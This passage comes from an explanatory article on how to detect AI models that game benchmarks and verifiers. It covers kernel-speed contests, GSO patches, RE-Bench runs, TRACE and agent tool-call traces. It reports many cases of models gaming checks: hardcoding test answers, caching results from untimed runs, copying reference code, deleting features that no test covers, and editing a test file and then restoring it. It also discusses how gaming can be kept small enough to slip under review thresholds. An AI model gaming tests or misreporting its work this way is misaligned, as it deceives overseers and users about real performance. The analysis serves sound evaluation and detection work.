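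The peak rate in the formula depends on numerical precision. The H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as BF16, which lowers the bound in the matrix example from 0.138 milliseconds to about 0.07. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds would then be possible for a kernel that converts its inputs to 8-bit numbers. A reviewer can calculate both bounds. A time between them suggests lowered precision, while a time below both needs another explanation.

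The bound must also match the chip's clock speed and cache contents. Lin and colleagues fix the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz and calculate the bound from peak rates at that frequency. If the chip ran 20% faster than the calculation assumed, a legitimate kernel could finish its arithmetic in 17% less time than the calculated minimum. Data left in the chip's cache, which is faster than main memory, can also let a kernel run faster than the memory limit allows unless the harness clears the cache first.

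### How much gaming stays above the bound

The largest false speedup that can escape a runtime bound is the honest runtime divided by the bound. If the best honest kernel for the H100 example takes 0.2 milliseconds, gaming can add an apparent speedup of up to 1.45× before the reported time reaches the bound of 0.138 milliseconds. In test case 4 of the GPU MODE contest, this limit was at least 3.88×, because the false time was still physically possible.

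The gap between the bound and an honest runtime is proportionally largest for small tasks, because start-up takes up much of the runtime and the bound ignores it. The Stanford lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that finished in microseconds and enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for instance, went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. The lab wanted to measure kernel quality more accurately, but the change also makes the bound a better test for gaming. A few microseconds of start-up hardly matter in a run of 7 milliseconds, so a good kernel can come much closer to the bound.

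Even on larger tasks, most kernels run somewhat slower than the bound. The kernels that NVIDIA's agents wrote had a median SOL score of 0.732, measured against the PyTorch reference. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the reference takes 100, this score corresponds to a runtime of about 68. That time could be cut by another quarter without going below the bound, so a patched clock that reports 20% less than the real time would pass a check against the bound.

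Lowered precision, the most common kind of gaming that Lin and colleagues flagged, can be even harder to catch this way. If memory sets the lower bound on runtime, faster arithmetic can't bring a kernel below it. Even when arithmetic sets the bound, a kernel that takes three times the bound will still take 1.5 times the bound after lower-precision numbers double its speed.

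## How large a speedup should prompt a review when no limit is known?

No single speedup threshold works for every case. For most software, nobody can calculate the shortest possible runtime, so reviewers compare a new program with a baseline, such as a reference program, an expert's solution, a rival entry or the same system's earlier results. A program several times faster than its baseline is worth reviewing. But a legitimate program can be 60 times as fast as a poor reference, and most of the gamed solutions in one benchmark were slower than the expert's.

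### Comparing with a reference program

A speedup over a reference program is easy to measure, but a slow reference makes ordinary work look exceptional. In these results on KernelBench tasks, the size of a speedup poorly separates honest programs from gamed ones. The 64× result comes from Li and colleagues, and the others come from *KernelBench-Verified*.

| Speedup | What the program did | Verdict |
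|---|---|---|
| 374× | GPT-5.5 returned the input of ReLU unchanged | Gamed |
| 235× | GPT-5.5 returned zeros in a task whose answer is always zero | Correct, but the task is faulty |
| 64× | CUDA-L1 scaled each row of a matrix instead of multiplying two full matrices | Honest |
| 8.5× | GPT-5.5 merged seven steps into one | Honest |
| 8.3× | Kimi K2.6 used the wrong labels | Classed as gamed, perhaps a mistake |
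| 4.3× | GPT-5.5 stopped a running product at zero | Classed as gamed, but debatable |
| 1.1× | Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculation with a constant | Classed as gamed |

The 8.5× and 8.3× speedups are almost the same size. In the 8.5× case, the reference ran seven separate kernels, each reading the data from main memory and writing it back. GPT-5.5's kernel read the data once, did all seven steps and wrote the result. Combining kernels this way is a standard optimization.

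In the second case, the task was to average an error over a large grid of predictions in which each column had its own label, +1 or −1. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, wrote a kernel that applied the labels by row instead. The predictions and labels were random, so the average came out almost the same and the kernel passed. Confusing rows with columns is a common programming error, so this may not have been deliberate.

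The 4.3× kernel computed the running product of long rows of random numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 steps the product was too small for the number format and became zero, so the kernel stopped and left zeros in the remaining places. *KernelBench-Verified* counts this as a hack. But zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut gives a wrong answer only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row.

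A 10× cutoff would miss the last three programs in the table and flag the honest 64× one. A 3× cutoff would catch more but also flag both honest programs.

### Measuring large speedups again

When Li and colleagues train CUDA-L1, they measure a kernel again if its speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous maximum. They repeat the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accept the result only if the two readings differ by less than 10%. If a kernel first scored 4.0×, they would accept a second reading of 3.7×, a difference of 7.5%, but reject one of 3.2×, a difference of 20%.

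The condition about the previous maximum matters only while that maximum is below 1.5×, because twice any higher figure is above 3×. It is useful for tasks where even a good kernel gains little, since a jump from 1.1× to 2.5× is surprising there, but it doesn't catch gradual changes. A system whose false speedup grew by 20% at a time would never double its previous maximum, and after six steps it would reach 2.99×, just below the other limit.

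The rule guards against noise. Li and colleagues gave each kernel a GPU to itself, ran it alternately with the reference for 30 minutes in random order, and took the median of seven averages. They still saw occasional false speedups, which they attributed to "GPU turbulence". Such a random disturbance is unlikely to recur on a second GPU. The rule doesn't reliably catch a kernel that hides its work on another stream, because the kernel will do so on both GPUs. It might reject some of these kernels by luck, since a tiny change in a runtime near zero changes the speedup a lot.

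In practice the rule let many through. An earlier version of the paper already included it and reported an average speedup of 17.7×, presumably the false 18× that came from hidden streams.

### How skewed the accepted speedups are

The two versions of the paper report these speedups across the 250 KernelBench tasks:

| | Earlier version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.22× | 1.17× |
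| Median | 1.81× | 1.42× |
| 75th percentile | 7.08× | 2.25× |
| Mean | 17.7× | 3.12× |
| Maximum | 449× | 120× |

The mean fell by 82% and the median by only 22%. A few extreme results can dominate a mean, so a mean far above the median is a reason to review the highest speedups first.

The corrected results are still very skewed. The ten highest speedups make up about 43% of the total, and the other 240 tasks average about 1.9×. At least three-quarters of the final kernels are below the 3× limit, so the rule would have required a second measurement for at most a quarter of them.

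### Which of these results people disputed

The 120× speedup comes from a faulty task. One step replaces every positive number with zero, and a later step replaces every negative number with zero, so the answer is always zero. CUDA-L1's program therefore skipped the calculation, which made it about 29 times as fast as the reference. It reached 120× by preparing the zeros in advance and returning them whenever the input had the expected shape.

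Li and colleagues present this as an impressive discovery, and the output is correct. *KernelBench-Verified* excludes the task because a speedup there comes from analyzing the specification rather than from skill at writing kernels. It also excludes the task behind CUDA-L1's third-highest result, 31×, for the same reason. Without these two tasks, CUDA-L1's mean would fall from 3.12× to about 2.5×.

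*CudaForge* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects more broadly that nine of CUDA-L1's ten fastest programs contain no custom kernel and rely on PyTorch's own operations. One of them is the 64× program, which multiplies a diagonal matrix (one with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal) by a full matrix. It scales each row of the full matrix, which gives the same answer as standard matrix multiplication for any input, with far less arithmetic. This is a legitimate result if the aim is a faster program, but it is little evidence of whether a model can write kernels.

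*CudaForge* also found many CUDA-L1 programs with speedups within about 5% of 1×, which no cutoff for high speedups would catch. In these programs, the custom kernel had failed to compile, and the program fell back on the PyTorch operation it was supposed to replace.

A commenter on the model-sharing site Hugging Face tested five randomly chosen CUDA-L1 problems, apparently from an earlier release. After fixing the timing errors and removing speed settings that the reference could also have used, the commenter found speedups below 1.5× on all five. Li and colleagues replied that they had fixed the synchronization problem and added comparisons with stronger PyTorch references. Five problems are too few to estimate a new average, but unequal settings can inflate moderate speedups as well as extreme ones.

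According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), researchers who revised a kernel-writing system from Sakana AI also found false speedups of 50× to 120×. When they excluded the KernelBench tasks that allowed shortcuts, the overall speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×.

### Comparing with an expert

An expert's solution shows how much improvement a task allows. In the BoringSSL example from the first section, the reference solution was 38 times as fast as the original code, so a cutoff of 3× would have flagged it. The cached version was 5.1 times as fast as the reference solution, so it stood out more clearly when the two were compared directly.

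GSO is a benchmark that tests how well models speed up real software by comparing their patches with an expert's. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert made the code 10 times as fast, the model must make it at least 9.5 times as fast.

Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe an LLM judge called HackDetector that looks for gaming in these patches. It works in three steps:

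1. It assembles a file with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short set of criteria for telling an improvement from a hack.
2. It gives the file to GPT-5 several times, and each time the model independently decides whether the patch is a hack and explains why.
3. It takes the majority verdict. The share of votes for that verdict is its confidence, so eight votes out of ten give a confidence of 80%.

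Shetty and Jain refined the system by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged. This helps reduce false alarms, but checking only flagged patches can't show how many hacks the judge missed.

On average, HackDetector flagged about 30% of the models' attempts as gamed. Gamed patches that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, but those that also reached 95% of the expert's speedup made up only 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, just over a quarter of the gamed patches that passed the tests were fast enough to succeed. The comparison is rough, because the 18% is an average across models and the 1% to 5% is a range.

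Most of the gaming in GSO therefore produced no unusually large speedup. The patches took shortcuts, such as handling only the inputs in the tests, but gained less speed than the expert did. A gamed patch that matched the expert would also look like an ordinary success, so a reviewer who read only the patches that clearly beat the expert would have found very little of the gaming.

Even when the gaming rate at the strict threshold is low, a large share of a model's successful patches may be gamed. GSO calculates the rate as a share of all tasks, and a model may succeed on only a few of them. If a model reaches the threshold on 10 of 100 tasks and games 3 of those, its gaming rate is 3%, but 30% of its successes are false. When GSO penalized models for gaming, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

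### Comparing with rivals and with earlier results

In July 2026, an entry in a GPU MODE contest took first place with a time of 1,203 microseconds. The second-placed entry took 7,100 microseconds, 5.9 times as long. The task was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large batches of matrices, a standard but slow calculation, on an NVIDIA B200.

An AI agent called Twinkle wrote the leading program and explained it in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. Like the caching kernels described earlier, the program solved each matrix during the untimed correctness check and returned the stored answer in the timed runs. Recognizing each matrix by its shape and 256 sampled numbers took most of the 1,203 microseconds.

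NVIDIA's practice of copying inputs to a new memory address would not have stopped this cache, because the program compared the input values. A harness would need to supply new matrices for every timed call. The entry soon came off the leaderboard because it reused work done before timing began.

The program's speedup over its own earlier version was an even clearer warning than its lead over second place. The cached version was 25 times as fast as the best version that solved every matrix during the timed run, which took 29,932 microseconds. The contestant whose account Twinkle used noticed the result and asked how the program had done it. Twinkle concludes that a large gain with no change in the mathematics is a reason to check what the timer covers.

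The contest's scoring method also made the gap suspicious. Each score was the geometric mean of the runtimes on thirteen sets of matrices, which is the thirteenth root of their product. Twinkle had found a legitimate shortcut that was roughly twelve times as fast on one set, but that lowers the overall score by only about 17%. To beat the second-placed entry by a factor of 5.9, a program would have to be 5.9 times as fast on a typical set, which a shortcut for one kind of matrix couldn't achieve.

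A cache can produce a much larger speedup in other cases. The speedups above 1000× in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* also came from a harness that reused its inputs. The size of the speedup depends on how long the full calculation takes and how quickly the program can look up the stored answer.

Comparing entries works only if some strong rivals are honest. If the second-placed program had used a cache too, the gap might have disappeared. A contestant can also hide a false result by making it less impressive. Twinkle's program could have waited until 6,900 microseconds had passed and still taken first place, with a believable lead of 3%. By July 13 the leading time on the board was 6,598 microseconds, only 7% below the earlier second-placed time.

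### How much gaming a high-score rule finds

METR compared two ways of finding gamed runs in a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 Anthropic model. One was its rule of reading runs with abnormally high scores, and the other was an LLM judge. People confirmed three gamed runs found by the rule and four found by the judge. Both methods found two of these runs, so there were five in all.

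If those five were the only ones, the rule had a recall of 3 out of 5, or 60%, and the judge had a recall of 80%. But both methods may have missed some. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they estimate the total from how many animals they catch twice. The same method, called capture-recapture, gives

estimated total = 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6.

The judge found two of the three gamed runs that the rule flagged, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all gamed runs. If its four runs are two-thirds of the total, the total is six. The two methods found five different runs between them, so one gamed run would have escaped both, and the rule's recall would be 50%.

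This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the lists shared one run, the same calculation would give 12, and if they shared three, it would give 4. The estimate also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a gamed run more likely to be on the other. But both methods probably find obvious gaming more easily, in which case the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the true total is higher than six.

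The rule also misses failed attempts, because they don't earn high scores. Such attempts aren't verifier gaming in the strict sense, but they show that the model is trying to game the verifier. After high scores revealed gaming by o3 in three groups of tasks, METR staff read every o3 run on those tasks and found far more examples, many of them failed attempts. An outlier can therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to examine than for picking out individual runs.

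## Is unusually short code a sign of hardcoded answers or stubs?

Very short code can point to a stub, or to a program that calls the reference it was supposed to replace. It is a poor sign of hardcoding, because a table of stored answers, unlike a general algorithm, grows with every test. Many gamed programs are as long as legitimate ones or longer. Constants copied from the tests, special cases for particular inputs and code that never runs are better clues to gaming than length.

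### Why a table of answers outgrows an algorithm

Suppose the task is to convert Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. An honest Python function takes 12 lines:

```python
def convert(numeral):
    values = {"I": 1, "V": 5, "X": 10, "L": 50, "C": 100, "D": 500, "M": 1000}
    total = 0
    previous = 0
    for letter in reversed(numeral):
        value = values[letter]
        if value < previous:
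            total -= value
        else:
            total += value
        previous = value
    return total
```

It reads the numeral from right to left and adds the value of each letter, or subtracts it if the letter to its right is worth more. With five tests, a hardcoded version takes 9 lines:

```python
def convert(numeral):
    answers = {
        "IV": 4,
        "IX": 9,
        "XII": 12,
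        "XL": 40,
        "MCMXCIV": 1994,
    }
    return answers[numeral]
```

The hardcoded version needs one line per test plus four others, while the honest function takes 12 lines however many tests there are. The hardcoded version is therefore shorter with five tests and equally long with eight. With 500 tests it takes 504 lines, 42 times as many as the honest function.

Line counts also depend on layout. A programmer could put all 500 answers on one line, so the number of characters is a safer measure, but it misses answers that the program reads from a separate file.

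A table isn't proof of gaming either. The honest function uses one for the values of the seven letters. Standard Roman numerals run from 1 to 3,999, so a table of all of them would be clumsy but correct for every input.

The fake C compiler from the first section shows the same growth on a real task. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 46 visible tests, each with a small C program. The agent ran these programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored each output next to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program that produced it. The resulting table was 2,900 lines long, or about 63 per test. At that rate, the table would have been longer than the genuine 7,900-line compiler after about 125 tests. Adding the 299 held-out tests would have taken nearly 19,000 more lines.

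### Copied references and unused kernels

The shortest gamed programs contain no hardcoded answers. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. In early experiments, a small model often copied the PyTorch reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. For ReLU, the copy needs only two lines of working code.

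The scoring rule encouraged copying the reference. A correct program scored 0.3 points plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored nothing. A copy of the reference, with a speedup of about 1×, scored about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that ran at half the reference's speed scored 0.8.

Other programs used the reference in ways that their length wouldn't reveal. Some contained a faulty CUDA kernel and fell back on PyTorch when it failed, like the CUDA-L1 programs in the previous section. Another defined a class with CUDA code, then a second class of the same name that inherited everything from the reference. Python keeps only the second definition, so the two extra lines disabled the whole kernel.

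*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six ways in which programs avoided the work, including the direct calls and copying kernels mentioned earlier. It also describes an automatic check that starts at the class the harness runs and follows every name in the code to its definition. If it finds no kernel, the program gets no reward. The last column shows what the check should catch, given how it works.

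| What the program does | Does a custom kernel run? | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the reference operation and has no kernel | No | Yes |
| Copies the reference's result with a kernel | Yes | No |
| Adds zeros or multiplies by ones with a kernel | Yes | No |
| Runs a kernel and discards the result | Yes | No |
| Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No | No |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | No | Yes |

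The first kind is usually the shortest, and the next two need only a kernel of a few lines. The last three can contain a complete kernel and be as long as a legitimate program. The check misses four of the six because it tests only whether the code mentions a kernel, not whether the kernel runs or contributes to the answer. An LLM judge therefore reads the programs that pass the check.

Simple rules about a program's text have similar limits. When training the Kevin model, Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to programs that contained PyTorch's standard operations, the error-handling words "try" and "except", or the placeholder "pass". In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Kevin in their own system and told it not to copy PyTorch or hardcode outputs. CUDA experts reviewed the programs from 15 rounds per task and found at least one gamed program on 22 of 50 tasks. On 4 tasks,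 every program was gamed. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that strict rules reject correct programs, while loose ones miss tricks such as hardcoded outputs.

A very short kernel can also be correct. In the always-zero KernelBench tasks from the previous section, a kernel that just writes zeros is correct for every input, so its short code reveals a faulty task.

### Three patches that made real software faster

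GSO, the benchmark that compares models' patches with an expert's, provides examples from widely used software. Shetty and Jain classify all three patches below as hacks, but only one made the code shorter.

The task was to speed up `exp`, NumPy's exponential function. The expert added faster routines for 16-bit numbers. GPT-5 instead replaced the public function with one that looks up 16-bit inputs in a table containing the answers for all 65,536 possible values.

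The table is large, but the code is only about a dozen lines long because the program calculates the entries when it first needs them. The code contains no values from the tests, and the stored answers are correct. Shetty and Jain object that the patch speeds up only the case that some tests measure and discards other behavior of NumPy's function. The objection about discarded behavior seems stronger, since a lookup table is a reasonable way to speed up a function with so few possible inputs.

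Hugging Face's Datasets library lets users select rows by number. If the row numbers are consecutive, the library can take them as one block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one at a time. The expert's patch checks for this in one line of code by comparing every number with a counter. The patch by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes six lines but checks only the first, middle and last numbers.

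The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes the check even though it isn't consecutive, because its middle number is 2 and its last is 4, as they would be in a consecutive list of five numbers starting at 0. The library then returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the user gets row 3 instead of row 7.

The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never passes by accident. To pass, a shuffle of the numbers from 0 to 999 must leave the first, middle and last in their original places, which happens about once in a billion shuffles. The gamed check has more code than the honest one but does far less computation, so a reviewer judging by length would have been misled.

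**A deleted feature.** Pydantic, a library for checking data, was slow at creating certain models (templates that describe what the data should look like) because it searched the whole chain of function calls each time to find which module had asked for the model. The developers' fix replaced this search with a direct lookup and changed nothing else.

Google's Gemini deleted the step that registered each new model under its name so that Python could find it later. Creating a model became almost instant, but pickling, Python's standard way to save an object and load it again, stopped working for these models. The tests still passed because none of them pickled a model.

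In this case the missing lines were the evidence of gaming, but legitimate optimizations also delete code, so a reviewer has to find out what the deleted lines did.

### The few lengths that researchers have measured

No study seems to be devoted to comparing the lengths of gamed and honest programs. The closest evidence comes from *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. Each agent did the task three times, starting from the same stub. When a program made a mistake, the harness showed the agent the right verse numbers.

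| Run | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 486 | 41 |

Every program with hardcoded verse numbers was longer than every program without them, so a reviewer who inspected only the shortest program would have missed the hardcoding. Among the Codex programs, those with more hardcoded numbers were also longer.

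Six runs are very few, though, and the two groups come from different agents. Codex also tried 16 to 30 changes per run, while Claude Code tried 12 or 13, and most of the changes Codex kept probably added code. If each hardcoded number took up one line, removing those lines would leave Codex's programs with 368 to 445 lines, still more than Claude Code's longest program. Hardcoding would explain the whole gap only if each number took up roughly two to four lines.

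In a second set of runs, the harness withheld the expected answers and scored the finished program on hidden data, and Codex hardcoded no verse numbers. The lengths of those programs would be a fairer comparison, because the same agent wrote them.

### Better clues than length

Askarbekuly and colleagues could measure hardcoding automatically by counting six-digit constants, because every verse number in their data has six digits. The count also includes any legitimate six-digit constants, and it can miss special cases that don't contain a verse number.

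*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an LLM judge that looks for values copied from the visible tests and functions that just return a constant such as True. Copying values makes a program longer as the number of tests grows, while returning a constant makes it very short. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), who trained teams of agents in the *Avalon-M1* project, also list both lookup tables and constant answers as kinds of reward hacking.

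Constants that match the expected answers don't prove that a program is gaming the verifier. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 programs that their model had written for contest problems. Sixty contained a gaming pattern, and 56 of them hardcoded the sample answers. All but one of the sixty failed every hidden test. The exception stored answers but didn't need them, because it also contained a correct general algorithm. Searching for the pattern in only the 566 programs that passed would have flagged just this program, which had solved the problem.

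Searching a program's code for test values can also miss gaming. The fake C compiler stored hashes of the test programs, so their text didn't appear in its code.

Some programs contain branches written for particular inputs. One Codex program merged two parts of a transcript only when certain words were missing, a rule that fitted a single recording. Another recognized one garbled transcript and returned its verse number. Such a branch may add only a line or two to a program of several hundred, so it barely changes the length. It can be identified by its condition, which describes one test rather than a general kind of input.

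Some special cases are legitimate, however. Askarbekuly and colleagues accept a table of the fourteen Quran chapter openings that consist of letter names, because the set is fixed and complete.

A reviewer can record which lines run during the tests. This would expose a kernel that sits in a dead branch or that nothing calls, but not one that runs and has its result discarded.

The unused code can be the software that the model was asked to improve. In another GSO task, o3 added an 18-line file that Python runs automatically when it starts. The file made Python load a different copy of NumPy, already installed on the machine, and inserted faster functions into it. The benchmark then timed that copy instead of the code that o3 was supposed to optimize, which never ran. Eighteen lines is an ordinary length for a patch, but a record of which files ran would have shown the problem immediately.

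A line count means little without other solutions to the same task. Zhao and colleagues report results for four C compilers, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision for a separate project.

| Program | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored outputs | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
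| Benchmark's reference compiler | about 50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The genuine compiler from the agent's run was 16% as long as the reference, so a rule that flagged anything under a fifth of the reference's length would have flagged both it and the fake. The genuine compiler was short because it was incomplete, and it failed nearly half of the visible tests.

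The fake is easier to spot when a reviewer considers length and test results together. It was 63% shorter than the earlier compiler from the same run, yet it passed 97% of the visible tests, compared with 53% for the earlier one. An unfinished program normally has to grow to pass more tests. A rewrite can occasionally make it both shorter and better, but a change this large should prompt a review. The search software that managed the run used only the visible score to compare programs, and it selected the fake.

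## Do few reasoning tokens or tool calls reveal a shortcut?

Low token and tool-call counts are weak signs of gaming. A model that has found the answer in its prompt can still write a long chain of thought, and an agent can work honestly for two hundred messages before it looks up the solution. Easy tasks also need few tokens and calls. For reasoning, a better clue is how early the model could have given a passing answer. A low tool-call count is weak evidence until a reviewer compares it with the same model's other runs of the task.

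### Cutting the reasoning short

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced TRACE, a method that measures how much of its reasoning a model needs in order to pass. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question in the usual way, with a chain of thought.
2. A program cuts the chain of thought at several points and makes the model answer at once from each shortened version.
3. The verifier scores these early answers. For a math problem, the model gives five answers at each point, and the reward is the share that pass. For a coding problem, it writes one program, and the reward is normally the share of tests that the program passes.
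4. The program plots the reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

A score near 1 means that the model could have passed almost from the start. Suppose two responses to a math problem give these rewards:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

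Between two neighboring points, the area is the average of the two rewards times 0.25, the distance between the points. Adding these areas gives 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975 for Response A and 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275 for Response B.

Two chains of thought might both be 1,000 tokens long and end in the same answer. But if the model could already answer correctly four times out of five before starting one of them, that suggests the answer didn't come from the reasoning. Padding the reasoning wouldn't hide this, because the extra text would only lengthen the stretch over which accuracy stays flat.

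A reviewer also needs a baseline score, and Wang and colleagues use the model's average before reinforcement learning. At that stage the model mostly solves easy problems, so the average shows how much reasoning those take. They classify the trained model's response to a harder problem as gamed if it scores above that average.

### Tests with planted loopholes

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small models, chiefly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on tasks with deliberate loopholes.

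| Task | Answer leaked in the prompt | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt contains a solution and tells the model not to use it | Accepts any program that contains the word "else" |

They could then identify the gamed responses. Where the correct answer had been leaked, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. Where the verifier was faulty, they removed the fault and scored the same response again.

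They report results as F1, a single number that combines positive predictive value and recall:

F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × recall ÷ (positive predictive value + recall).

If precision and recall are both 60%, F1 is 0.6. If every flag is right but the method catches only 5% of the gamed responses, F1 is just under 0.1.

In one setup, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on problems that all leaked their answers, then gave it new problems with and without leaks. They compared TRACE with a much larger model that read each chain of thought and judged whether it was honest. On math, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, against about 0.7 for the larger model. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored under 0.1.

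The larger model detected gaming in math mainly through logical errors, such as a calculation that changed abruptly to reach the leaked answer. In code, the trained model copied the solution and wrote a plausible explanation for it, so there was little to detect. An F1 of 0.6 is much better than 0.1, but it still means many mistakes.

Chain-of-thought length did not distinguish models that gamed the verifier from honest ones. As one model learned to exploit the leaked math answers, the length of its reasoning changed much as it did for a model trained without the leaks.

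A model can game a verifier without saving tokens, as happened with the verifier that accepted negative numbers. In one response, the model worked through a whole calculation, reached 22, and gave −22 as its final answer. TRACE caught this kind of gaming because the model also gave negative answers when the program cut its reasoning short. A high TRACE score therefore means that the model didn't need its reasoning to pass, even if it did a lot of it.

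Some shortcuts do use reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues also disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn this shortcut but eventually earned nearly the full reward. Because the model had to do the calculation, it tended to write down the steps, which the larger model could recognize. Reading the reasoning therefore worked better on shortcuts that took some effort than on direct leaks.

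TRACE can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and gave both groups to a language model, which detected that the problems in one group began with the leaked answers. The experiment failed when they grouped the responses by the larger model's verdicts instead.

### When an honest answer comes early

An honest response can get a high TRACE score if the model already knows the answer. For example, 7 × 8 needs no reasoning, so an honest response scores close to 1. A problem the model remembers from its training data would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues designed TRACE for problems that require reasoning, and they warn that it is unsuitable when the model can answer directly or guess.

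Guessing raises the score even when the reasoning matters. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses at random until it finishes its reasoning. The rewards are 0.25 at the first four points and 1 at the last, which gives a score of 0.34. If the question had no options, the first four rewards would be 0 and the score would be 0.125.

Careful checking also raises the score. A model that finds the answer halfway through and spends the rest of its reasoning verifying it might have rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.625. Reinforcement learning can make models more likely to do this, which would push the scores of honest responses above a threshold set before training. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the increase on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold to match.

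The threshold can also be too high from the start. If the model already exploits leaked answers before training, its inflated average score raises the threshold, and later gaming may stay below it.

TRACE needs a chain of thought to cut, so it cannot score a model that writes none. Wang and colleagues had this problem with their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which stopped writing any reasoning in the code tasks where any program with "else" passed. A token count would have been more useful here, since a model that drops its reasoning during training while its reward rises deserves a closer look. But some models answer without reasoning by design, so zero reasoning tokens is suspicious only for a model that normally reasons.

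Outside reviewers often can't see the reasoning of commercial models, so they usually have to rely on what an agent did, such as the files it opened, the edits it made and the tests it ran.

### How soon agents cheat

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) recorded every tool call that three Claude 5.5 models made on short programming tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark that makes some tasks impossible, for instance by changing one expected value in the tests. A sorting task might include a test that expects [3, 1, 2] to become [1, 3, 2]. No correct function can pass such a test, so any solution that passes must have gamed it.

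Ghosh analyzed 55 gamed passes. In each one, the agent had added a special case or bent a rule to satisfy the wrong test. Agents had up to 30 turns (a turn is one model response), but the median cheat came at turn 4. In 16 runs (29%), the agent wrote the special case into its first implementation, before it had run any tests. In the other 39, the agent had seen at least one failed test run.

A long series of failures didn't make cheating more likely. When one gamed run and one other run were picked at random, the gamed run had the longer series of failed tests 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The agents apparently read the tests, saw the contradiction and wrote code to fit it.

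Turn 4 is early, but an honest agent could also finish a one-function task in about four turns by reading the instructions, reading the tests, writing the function and running it. Ghosh's impossible tasks can't show whether cheating is faster than honest success, because no honest run can pass them. The runs without a cheat all failed, and a failing agent may keep trying for a long time. Across all versions of the tasks, about a fifth of the runs with the standard prompt reached the 30-turn limit.

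Some of the agents' tricks took extra tool calls. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the test file so that the impossible test would always pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. At least one of these runs ended in a gamed pass. The final files showed no sign of the edit, so only the record of tool calls revealed it.

### Why harder tasks take more steps

Most research on the length of agent runs compares successes with failures, not honest passes with gamed ones. It still shows that task difficulty can easily distort comparisons of run length.

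*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. This could be because agents take aimless steps when they are stuck, or because they fail more often on hard bugs, which take longer anyway.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two explanations with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. They compared the runs in two ways:

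| What stays the same | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Task | Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% |
| Task | Agent | Successful runs were longer on 63% of tasks, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 |

Every agent takes more steps on harder tasks, so the relation between work and success reverses when difficulty is held fixed. Agents that succeed then tend to do slightly more work than those that fail. The better agents generally read more code before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing.

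Neither comparison holds both the agent and the task fixed, because each agent attempted each task only once. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failure. The same caution should apply to detecting gaming, because gaming also depends on task difficulty.

A standard outlier rule, which flags values more than two standard deviations below the average, would also miss short runs. On the human-checked part of SWE-bench, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that successful runs by the agent OpenHands averaged 54 steps with a standard deviation of 40. The cutoff would therefore be a negative number of steps, so no run could be short enough to flag. By their figures, even the shortest successful run is above the cutoff in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.

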